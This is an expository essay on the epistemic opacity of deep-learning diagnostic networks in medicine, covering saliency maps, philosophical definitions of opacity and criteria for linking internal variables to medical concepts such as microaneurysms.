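# Epistemic opacity of deep learning in medicine and concept-based interpretability

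## Neural networks in diagnosis and what their users cannot see

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the steps, and a training procedure sets the millions of numerical constants in them using cases that doctors have already diagnosed, so nobody writes down rules for diagnosis. The network can be accurate, but neither its engineers nor the clinicians who use it can follow how it reaches a particular diagnosis. Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity. Research on concept-based interpretability tries to reduce it by linking quantities inside the network to findings that medicine already has names for.

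### From image to diagnosis

A digital image is a table of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The network passes this table through a sequence of layers, each made up of many units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds up the products and another constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. In the convolutional networks common in medical imaging, a unit receives numbers from only a small patch of the previous layer. The network applies the same weights at every position, so one set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel.

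Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe a typical case. Their network takes a chest radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 by 10 activations. The network averages every channel over its 100 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers a₁ to a₁₀₂₄, and computes from them a score for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart:

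z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Each finding has its own weights and bias b. A final function converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and the program flags the finding if that number exceeds a threshold.

Training sets the weights. The program processes a batch of labeled radiographs and measures how far its outputs are from the labels. It then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Chapagai and colleagues ran their full network through 76,491 training radiographs twelve times. Because the procedure compares only the final output with a label, it doesn't constrain what the numbers in between mean. Chapagai and colleagues note that networks trained this way read chest radiographs about as well as radiologists do when the images come from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The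 networks often do worse on images from other hospitals.

An internal variable is any quantity that a network computes between input and output. It may be the activation of one unit or a direction across many units, meaning a weighted sum of their activations, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. Directions matter because training does not force the network to represent each pattern with a single unit.

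### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye and sort the photographs into five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Graders look for lesions such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in capillary walls that appear in the photographs as small red dots. Microaneurysms are crucial for recognising the early stages of the disease.

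Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained three networks of different design on 68,074 retinal photographs. The networks' agreement with the human grades was 0.79 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers then used a separate set of 81 photographs in which retinal specialists had marked, pixel by pixel, every microaneurysm and three other kinds of lesion. Microaneurysms are a good test case because the specialists' marks show, independently of any network, where the lesions are. Microaneurysms are also a hard test case because they make up only 1% of the marked pixels.

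Each training label was a single grade for a photograph, with no information about lesions. A network that grades well may therefore have learned to detect microaneurysms or to rely on something else that tends to accompany them, and its accuracy does not show which.

AI systems that grade diabetic retinopathy are in clinical use, though unevenly. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, report that a system from Google and its sister company Verily has screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. In a sample of 4,537 patients, it recognised 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases and correctly placed 96.4% of the other patients below that level. In the United States, a database of 107 million patients held 3,440 billing records for AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023. Steinzor and Armstrong (2026),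 in *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, point to the price of the tools and the time that retinal photography takes in understaffed clinics. Across medicine, Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market by December 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives the higher figure for September 2026, with radiology having the most devices. Both counts cover permitted devices, so they are little evidence of daily use, and only three of the devices Lunde counted had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

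### What there is to inspect

The network has no hidden parts, in the sense that anyone who has the program can print out every weight and, for any photograph, every activation. With enough patience, a person could redo the arithmetic by hand and arrive at the same grade.

A printout of a network's activations does not show what each number represents. If channel 517 has an activation of 2.3 at some position in a patient's photograph, nothing in the printout indicates whether that value corresponds to a microaneurysm, dust on the lens, or both. Ordinary software is easier to interpret because a programmer chose what each variable would hold, and so is a decision tree, because each fork tests a feature that somebody named beforehand. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) draws the same contrast to explain why people call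 networks black boxes.

Even a full set of labels for the activations would not explain why they add up to one grade rather than another. In the Indian sample, the system graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate. (It still referred all four to a specialist, because moderate disease is enough for a referral.) An ophthalmologist who made that mistake could go back to the photograph and say which haemorrhage she had overlooked or thought unimportant. Someone with the network's activations could reproduce the four wrong grades exactly, but could not tell whether the network had missed a lesion or had detected it and given it too little weight.

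### Saliency maps

The usual response in medical imaging is to display a saliency map next to the result. This is a picture, often a coloured heatmap over the original image, that marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient: for each pixel, it shows how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works with the channels of a late layer. It weights each channel by its influence on the score, adds the weighted channels together position by position, and drops negative totals. For a network like the chest classifier above, the total at position p before that last step is

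M(p) = w₁A₁(p) + w₂A₂(p) + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄(p)

where A₁(p) is the activation of channel 1 at that position and the weights are the ones in the formula for z. Summed over all 100 positions, M comes to exactly 100 times (z − b). The map is thus the score itself, spread out over the image.

At each position, the formula adds up the contributions of 1,024 channels and keeps only the total. If one channel responded to microaneurysms and another to dust, a bright spot would look the same whichever of them had produced it. The map therefore shows where the influential evidence is, but not what it is. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats locating a region and attributing a physical property to it as two separate elements of interpretability.

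Readers of heatmaps tend to infer for themselves what the network detected in the bright areas. *Graph-enhanced multimodal fusion of vascular biomarkers and deep features*, a 2026 paper on retinopathy, presents Grad-CAM maps that highlight dense vessels and the border of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The paper interprets this as a sign that the predictions are based on clinically meaningful markers, since small vessel irregularities in these areas are associated with the disease. But healthy eyes also have vessels and an optic disc, and the maps do not distinguish irregular vessels from normal ones.

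A region can be bright even if it has no connection with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a small example. Let Y be the disease, let X₂ be a disturbance that is independent of it, and let the measurement be X₁ = Y − X₂. The best possible model computes X₁ + X₂, which equals Y. A gradient map of that model gives X₂ as much importance as X₁, although the model uses X₂ only to cancel the disturbance in X₁. In a photograph, the disturbance could be the lighting, and a clinician who saw a bright patch on healthy tissue might wrongly conclude that the network had mistaken it for a lesion.

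Van Craenendonck and colleagues compared maps with lesions directly, applying ten map-making methods to their three networks. They laid a 10 by 10 grid over each photograph and measured what fraction of the 15 cells with the largest area marked as lesion were also among the 15 cells the map highlighted most strongly. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 depending on the combination of network and method, which is better than random maps but still low. For microaneurysms alone, the best combination reached 0.42. Low overlap is hard to interpret because the network may have relied on something other than the lesions, or the map may misrepresent what the network relied on.

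There was already good reason to suspect that maps can misrepresent the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change beyond recognition. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the layers, stayed practically the same, as did maps from its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation also highlighted plausible parts of the images when the networks had been trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. The researchers argued that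 if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

*Deep learning algorithm predicts diabetic retinopathy progression in individual patients*, from 2019, reports that its networks seem to focus mainly on haemorrhages and microaneurysms. The evidence is a set of maps made with Guided Backpropagation, which was chosen because its maps were the most salient of the methods tried. Guided Backpropagation also matched microaneurysms best in the comparison by Van Craenendonck and colleagues. But a good match is weak evidence about the network, because a microaneurysm is a small dot with an edge all round it, and an edge detector might also match it well.

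Recent results are more mixed. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on their chest classifier, and Grad-CAM passed. After they randomised the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 on average). Yet on a Stanford benchmark, the hottest point of the map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined for only 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists marked by hand. To test whether the maps could reveal mistakes, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest for each flagged finding, and checked whether correct flags scored higher than false alarms. At the training hospital the measure did no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance). In Hanoi it reached 0.618, still below the network's own confidence at 0.685. The measure is coarse because it ignores where in the chest the heat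 falls, but the problem is probably more general, since strong misleading evidence for a disease lies in the chest just as real evidence does.

Another way to test a map is to erase the regions it ranks highest and see how fast the network's confidence drops. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for a network that classifies breast MRI scans, and found that the result depends on how the regions are erased. When they painted regions black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking 0.355 (lower is better), so the maps looked barely better than random. When they instead removed the same regions from the network's computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The network classified only 57% of cases correctly, and more accurate networks may behave differently. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines erasure with two checks of location.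 Every medical vision-language model it examines (a network that handles both images and text) fails at least one of the three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays pass them all.

Insensitivity to the weights is therefore a fault of certain methods, and a developer can avoid it by choosing others. A heat map's other limitation is harder to fix, because the format shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. Even a flawless map that highlighted only one microaneurysm would not show whether the network responded to the lesion as such or to any small dark dot. An ophthalmologist would want a different kind of statement, for example that a certain internal variable rises when microaneurysms are present and that the grade rises with it. She could check that statement against lesions that specialists have marked without the network, and might find it false. Researchers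 have several techniques for finding such variables. One uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that separate images with a given finding from images without it.

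## What epistemic opacity means and which kinds a clinical network has

Whether a variable that tracks microaneurysms would make the retinopathy network less opaque depends on what opacity means. The term comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, in which a program calculates step by step how a system such as the climate develops. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, introduced it in a 2004 book. As Beisbart (2021) reports in *Opacity thought through*, Humphreys originally called simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and check most of their steps.

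### Humphreys's two definitions

Five years after the book, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions that cover processes of any kind:

- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

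X is a "cognitive agent", which here means a person. Plain opacity can disappear with study. A new doctor at an eye clinic may not know that the grading software crops each photograph before analysing it, and reading the manual makes the software less opaque to her. Essential opacity remains however much she reads, because it results from the limits of human abilities. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. He saw this as part of a wider problem, the "anthropocentric predicament" of having to evaluate methods that exceed our own abilities.

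Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the main obstacle to understanding a program is its size, not its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow live, but a programmer can read the code and logs afterwards. Going through every step of a large program, however, could take longer than a lifetime. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque if the responsible decision-maker cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. By this definition, an audit that took engineers a month might make a network transparent to a regulator but leave it opaque to a doctor with a patient in the room.

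Both of Humphreys's definitions rely on the phrase "epistemically relevant element", which he does not define. Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if someone has to know it to trust or understand the result. Humphreys adds that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and he gives two examples. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification for the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the instrument shows something real.

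Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, argues that this vagueness creates a dilemma. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, they are clearly relevant, but few enough that a scientist can know what each one produced. If they are single additions, no human can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the definition does not make the simulation opaque. The same problem arises for diagnostic networks. The last step of the chest classifier described above takes 14,336 multiplications (1,024 for each of 14 findings), and a radiologist has no obvious need to know the result of any particular one. Relevance also cannot depend only on what a person wants to know, because, as Beisbart points out, a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

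### Checking the steps and understanding the outcome

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to make the definition more precise by treating a computation as an argument. The relevant elements are then the steps that justify the conclusion, and a process is opaque to X at t if X does not have access to all these steps and cannot survey them. An argument is surveyable if it is finite and X can check it in a finite time. They take the idea of surveyability from a debate about mathematical proofs. The proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, relies on a computer to check more than 1,000 map configurations, too many for a person to check by hand in a reasonable time.

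What counts as one step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may treat its output as a single step. Durán and Formanek also take "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity to mean impossible for someone with a human's limited time, space and mental capacity. They don't take it to mean logically impossible, because the idea of a person checking a billion additions contains no contradiction. They argue that people can still be justified in believing the results of opaque processes if those processes are reliable.

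Hardly anyone doubts that the computer running a diagnostic network multiplies correctly, so surveyability doesn't capture the main worry. Beisbart makes a similar point about simulations. Engineers know that they cannot check a simulation by hand, so they test the program on problems whose solutions they know. He then imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping which of those earlier values was the reason. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one of them had been different. She has surveyed the whole process and still doesn't understand its outcome. Someone who had the retinopathy network's activations for the four patients it wrongly graded as moderate would be in the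 same position.

Beisbart therefore defines opacity in terms of understanding. A particular use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, after setting the method up and applying it for the first time, find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. The method itself is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are. He draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which holds that a person who understands why something happened can also reason about similar cases. In one of his examples, a British Met Office climate model projected that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who fully understood this outcome could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, and what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

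He distinguishes three levels of explanation for such an outcome. A physical explanation describes the electrical processes in the computer, and a computational one goes through the calculations. Both are far too detailed for a person to know. A representational explanation describes the modelled ocean and atmosphere, their starting state and the laws that govern them. Scientists can know this kind of explanation even if they cannot predict what every change would do.

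Diagnostic networks have almost nothing at the representational level, because their makers assign meaning only to the input photograph and the output grade. Beisbart (2026) concludes in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* that Humphreys's notion of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning but explains only part of what scientists complain about. Another cause of their complaints is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Concept links are an attempt to supply such descriptions.

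Changing a program's input and running it again shows what would have happened with that input. Beisbart argues that this is hardly easy with a climate model, because it needs so much computing time. His argument does not apply to a retinopathy network, because an engineer could darken any pixel in a photograph and see the new grade almost at once. But an ophthalmologist wants to know what the grade would have been without the haemorrhage, and for that she needs to know which change to the pixels or activations amounts to removing it.

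Beisbart's definition refers to average scientists who set up the method themselves, so it does not distinguish between a manufacturer who knows a great deal about a product and a clinic that knows very little. Humphreys's definition does, which is why it remains useful in medicine.

### Where opacity comes from, and how much of it there is

Most accounts trace opacity to a person's shortcomings, such as a lack of skill, poor working practices or human nature. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the person's limits or change with them. He calls this opacity agent-neutral and agent-independent.

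Training offers a possible example. The final weights of the chest classifier can depend on the order in which the program went through the batches of radiographs. If nobody saved that order, a cleverer engineer would be no better able to say how a particular weight came to have its value. (Someone with unlimited computing power could perhaps try every order until one reproduced the weights, so even this case is arguable.)

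Another candidate is a channel that corresponds to nothing in medicine. No amount of intelligence would discover a medical meaning that the channel does not have. A defender of Humphreys could answer that there is then no unknown fact about the meaning, only the ordinary human difficulty of handling many numbers without names. The disagreement is partly about whether people need to know that the channel has no medical meaning. In a clinic they surely do, because a doctor who assumes that every strong activation reflects some finding will misread the channel.

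Humphreys's definitions are all or nothing, although he mentions that readers could construct a notion of partial opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to the same person over time. Human nature then sets a floor below which the opacity of some processes cannot fall. San Pedro's example of a reduction is a pendulum of length L, which moves according to the equation

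d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Standard analytic methods do not solve this equation, so a computer has to approximate the motion numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing one with the other gives an equation with a solution that a person can derive and check:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts. San Pedro regards this simplified process as fully transparent. But the simplification works only for part of the range: the angle exceeds its sine by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. San Pedro also considers the objection that the expert knowledge behind a simplification may itself be opaque, so that the opacity moves elsewhere without disappearing.

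Concept links raise both issues, because they also replace a complicated process with a simpler description. A statement such as "the grade rises with the microaneurysm variable" might be true of sharp photographs and false of blurred ones. A clinician who relies on it also has to trust the researchers who established it, and their methods may be as hard for her to assess as the network was.

### Four test cases

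Consider a network with only three weights. It receives two numbers, the darkness of a small spot (x) and the darkness of the area around it (y), and computes

h = max(0, 2x − 2y) and score = 5h

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, then h is 0.6 and the score is 3. If the surrounding area had been darker, at 0.9, h and the score would both have been 0. Anyone can check these steps in seconds and work out what a different input would have done, so the network is transparent by Durán and Formanek's standard and very nearly so by Beisbart's. Someone who knows all this may still not know whether h responds to microaneurysms. A speck of dust on the lens would also raise h. If the medical meaning of h is an epistemically relevant element, this tiny network is opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to anyone who doesn't know that meaning.

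A linear risk score with 10,000 terms raises the opposite problem. Suppose each term is a named item from a patient's record, such as age or a blood value, multiplied by a published weight. A person who needed five seconds per term could recompute the score in about 14 hours, so she can survey it. Some questions about alternatives are also easy, since raising one item by one unit changes the score by exactly that item's weight. But there may be no short explanation of why a patient's score is high. If 5,200 terms push it up a little and 4,800 push it down a little, the only complete explanation is the full list, which nobody can keep in mind. The score is therefore fairly opaque by Beisbart's standard, even though every variable in it has a clear meaning.

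Suppose a company computes a score from five questions with a secret formula. The score is opaque, in Humphreys's plain sense, to the doctor who uses it. It is not essentially opaque, because nothing in human nature prevents her from learning a five-term formula, and it was never opaque to the employee who wrote it. By Beisbart's definition it is hardly opaque, since the scientists who built it understand its outcomes easily. This result is odd for a patient who wants to know why she scored badly, and it arises because his definition concerns the method and not who has access to it.

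The last case is a drug that relieves symptoms through an unidentified mechanism. Humphreys's definitions cover any process, so the drug's action is currently opaque to everyone, though perhaps not essentially opaque, because researchers may still discover the mechanism. The definition by Durán and Formanek does not apply, because a chemical reaction in the body is not an argument and has no steps of justification. People often compare opaque networks with such drugs, but the drug's intermediate events are unknown and still have to be measured, while a network's intermediate numbers are all available and need to be interpreted.

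### Kinds of opacity

Because the cases differ so much, several authors have divided opacity into kinds. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, report that Jenna Burrell made an early division in 2016, into three forms by source. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states, as with the five-question score. The second is technical illiteracy, where the user lacks the training to read the code. The third comes from the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people apply them. Creel quotes Burrell's explanation that machine learning optimises mathematically in a very large number of dimensions, which does not match how humans reason and assign meanings. A hospital could deal with secrecy by contract and with illiteracy by training its staff, but neither measure would remove the third form.

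Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three objects of knowledge:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

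People can have any of these without the others. For instance, cosmologists who compared two standard software packages found coding errors unknown to the research community, although both packages implemented the same model. In Creel's example of a problem with a particular run, cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a computer on a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this. In an eye clinic, a comparable fault might be a new camera that compresses its images more heavily than the old one.

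A neural network is hard to fit into this scheme because it involves two algorithms. One is the procedure that adjusts the weights, which engineers choose and can know completely. The other is the rule that the trained network applies to photographs, which is harder to know. Creel grants that, at least in smaller networks, a person could trace how every unit responds to a new image and predict the classification, but would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency even when people know how the code realises it.

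Some philosophers of science draw a related distinction between how a network works and what it has learned. How-opacity concerns the process by which training changes the network's calculations in response to data. What-opacity concerns the features of the data that the network has come to rely on. Researchers can study either one without studying the other. An engineer could track the weights through training and learn a good deal about how they settle without knowing that the images show retinas. An ophthalmologist could use an image editor to remove the microaneurysms from a set of test photographs and see whether the grades change. If they did, she would have learned something about what the network uses without looking at the weights. What-opacity matters more for medical science, particularly when a network relies on a feature that nobody has described.

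Facchini and Termine argue that Burrell's and Creel's classifications focus on the system and neglect what different users want from it. They note that vision scientists regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based programs, because networks can show how something built like a brain might carry out visual tasks. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a deep network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. Facchini and Termine propose their own three kinds of opacity.

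Access opacity is a limit on what people can find out about the parts of the system and the role each part plays. It can affect the training data, the learning procedure or the trained model. Link opacity arises when a model does not provide enough information about the phenomenon it models, such as the causes of a disease, its mechanism or the laws that govern it. Semantic opacity is a lack of usable meaning. It includes content opacity, where people cannot tell what the stored information means, and inferential opacity, where they cannot make sense of the steps by which the system processes that information.

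The word "link" has two meanings here. In link opacity, it means the connection between a whole model and the disease, whereas a concept link connects one internal variable with one medical concept and so addresses content opacity. Facchini and Termine hold that no kind of opacity implies another by definition, but that scientists who cannot interpret a model will also find it hard to learn about the disease from it.

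### Which properties of a network make it opaque

A remedy for opacity has to change whatever causes it. People blame at least five properties of deep networks: they are very large, they compute with continuous quantities, they use nonlinear functions, their internal variables have no assigned meaning, and training builds the networks up gradually from batches of data. One way to test whether a property causes opacity is to add it to a model that people can easily follow, such as a small decision tree, and see whether the model becomes hard to follow.

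Size makes a model hard to follow, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a million forks. Continuous quantities and nonlinearity do not. A tree that asks whether a patient is older than 60.5 years is clear, and most people can understand an income tax with a threshold, which is nonlinear. Training in batches can make it impossible to say how the data led to the final weights, even in a model with two weights, but it does not make the finished model any harder to use or predict.

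The property most relevant to concept links is that the network's internal variables have no assigned meaning. One argument that this is harmless is that many scientific variables also combine others. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and it does not make physics opaque. On this view, an internal variable becomes hard to understand only when it combines too many inputs, so the problem is again size.

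This argument is only partly convincing. Momentum has an established place in physics, and physicists know what follows from a change in it. The variable h in the three-weight network has an equally simple formula, but an ophthalmologist still has to find out whether it has any place in medicine. Testing the properties one at a time may also miss their combined effect. A lack of meaning might be harmless in a small model but serious in a large one, where nobody can fall back on the formula. A concept link helps whether the problem is size or missing meaning, because it replaces a long formula over thousands of pixels with one named variable that has a meaning.

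### What a concept link could change

The table applies these kinds of opacity to the retinopathy network. It shows how finding an internal variable that really represents microaneurysms would affect each kind.

| Kind of opacity | In the retinopathy network | Effect of a true concept link |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The manufacturer does not release the weights | None; outsiders usually need the activations to find a link at all |
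| Technical illiteracy | The ophthalmologist cannot read the code | Some; the link uses her vocabulary, but the evidence for it may be technical |
| Scale | The grade depends on too many numbers to keep in mind | Some, if a few linked variables account for most of the grade |
| Functional | Nobody can state the rule that leads from photograph to grade | Some; the link supplies one part of the rule |
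| Structural | Engineers may not know how the software carries out the calculation | None |
| Run | Staff may not know that a camera or computer changed the image that day | None directly |
| How the network learned | Nobody can trace the weights back to particular training photographs | None |
| What the network learned | Nobody knows which features of the retina it relies on | Large, if the grade actually depends on the linked variable |
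| Access | Users cannot examine the training data, the learning procedure or the trained model | None for the data and the procedure; some for the model |
| Link (to the disease) | The network does not reveal what causes retinopathy | None directly; doctors may already know the causes of the named lesion |
| Semantic: content | The activations have no medical meaning | Large for the linked variable, none for the others |
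| Semantic: inferential | The steps from activations to grade make no medical sense | Some, but only if researchers also find out how the variable affects the grade |

The four patients whose disease the network graded too low show why the last two rows are separate. If another variable stood for haemorrhages, a low value for a patient with obvious haemorrhages would mean that the network had failed to detect them, and a high value would mean that the error arose later, between that variable and the grade. The link between the variable and haemorrhages would not explain why a high value had too little effect, because that depends on the remaining weights and on any other variables that lowered the grade.

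The harm a mistake could do partly determines how much of the remaining opacity a clinic can accept. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that value judgments about such harm affect the problem of opacity even when researchers' interests stay the same. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be false. Where it is greater, the article argues, scientists need stronger evidence that a model fits the world and more transparency about the inferences the model makes. In screening, grading severe disease as moderate still leads to a referral, whereas grading it as absent could send a patient home without treatment. A concept link accurate enough to explain the first error might be too unreliable to rule out the second.

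## What it takes for an internal variable to stand for a medical concept

"This variable represents microaneurysms" sounds like one claim, but it combines at least four. A researcher with evidence for the weakest can easily appear to have established them all. In order of strength, they are:

1. People can read the concept from the variable, because its value carries information about whether an eye has microaneurysms.
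2. The variable responds to microaneurysms themselves and not to their usual companions, such as haemorrhages.
3. The network uses the variable to compute its output.
4. The variable keeps tracking microaneurysms in new hospitals and new patients.

A full concept link requires all four conditions, and a variable can meet some without meeting the others. For example, a network may use a variable that responds only to haemorrhages, or ignore one that tracks microaneurysms perfectly.

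The list builds on work by philosophers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for representation in networks that process language: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

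### Information about a concept

To find out whether people can read a concept from a variable, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. Harding interprets a probe's success in terms of mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Let Z be whether the eye has microaneurysms, and let h be the variable. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, before anyone looks at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. If half of all eyes have microaneurysms, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a variable that always determined Z would remove all of it. The probe's expected cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, is never smaller than H(Z | h). If the probe's error is small, h therefore carries a good deal of information about Z.

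Finding information about microaneurysms in a layer of the retinopathy network is weak evidence that the layer represents them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The layer therefore cannot contain more information about microaneurysms than the photograph did, and few people would conclude that the raw pixels represent microaneurysms.

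The format of the information also matters. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of signals leaving the human retina, which contain information about which object a person is looking at, but which the brain has to process further before a simple decoder could extract it. Many researchers therefore allow a probe to compute only a weighted sum of activations. If such a probe succeeds, the information is at least in a form that later layers could easily use.

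Correlation alone doesn't determine what a variable stands for. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of a texture. A variable that responds to small red dots in retinal photographs would similarly correlate with microaneurysms, small haemorrhages and how advanced the disease is.

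One way to distinguish a concept from features that often occur with it is to test whether the variable helps predict the concept when those features are already known. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure how much a network's activations reveal about a property beyond what a chosen baseline reveals. Their case study concerns parts of speech, with a simple encoding of each word as the baseline. For the retinopathy network, the baseline could be the number of haemorrhages that specialists had counted in each photograph. If the variable did not improve the prediction of microaneurysms once the haemorrhage count was known, it would probably be responding to haemorrhages or to something that varies with them. This method can only account for co-occurring features that somebody has recorded.

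### Use and error

A network's activations may carry specific, well-formatted information about a concept that plays no part in the diagnosis. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the processes on which the prediction depends. To apply Harding's criterion of use, researchers reduce the information about the concept in the activations, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether the network performs worse. Leaving them otherwise unchanged is difficult because the same activations can carry information about several properties. An intervention aimed at microaneurysms may also damage information about haemorrhages, and the fall in performance could come from either.

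Freiesleben thinks the evidence that a network uses a variable is weak when the variable is a single unit. In experiments on ordinary photographs, researchers matched units with concepts and then removed units one at a time. Accuracy for the affected classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would hardly affect how well the network recognizes airplanes, but the small effect of removing one unit may only mean that the others compensate for it.

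Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires that a variable could, in principle, be wrong about an input. This matters partly because people use representations to explain failures as well as successes. For example, the retinopathy network might miss early disease because the microaneurysm variable was low for an eye that had microaneurysms. Harding notes that such errors can occur without a malfunction if the inputs have changed, as when a hospital buys a different camera.

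The amount of information a variable carries about something does not show whether the variable represents it correctly. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing glasses that swap left and right, who reaches to the wrong side for a cup. Her visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, because the swap is consistent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Whatever the best general theory of representation turns out to be, clinicians need criteria that allow for error, because they have to know how often the variable is wrong about their own patients.

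### Why the concept needs its own definition

A variable can misclassify an eye only if something other than the variable determines whether the eye has microaneurysms. Suppose a researcher collects the 100 photographs with the highest values of a variable, notices small red dots in most of them and names the variable "microaneurysm". If she then counts every photograph with a high value as showing a microaneurysm, her label cannot turn out to be wrong. The variable will appear specific, and equally reliable in every hospital, whether or not the eyes have microaneurysms, because she has defined the concept by the variable's values.

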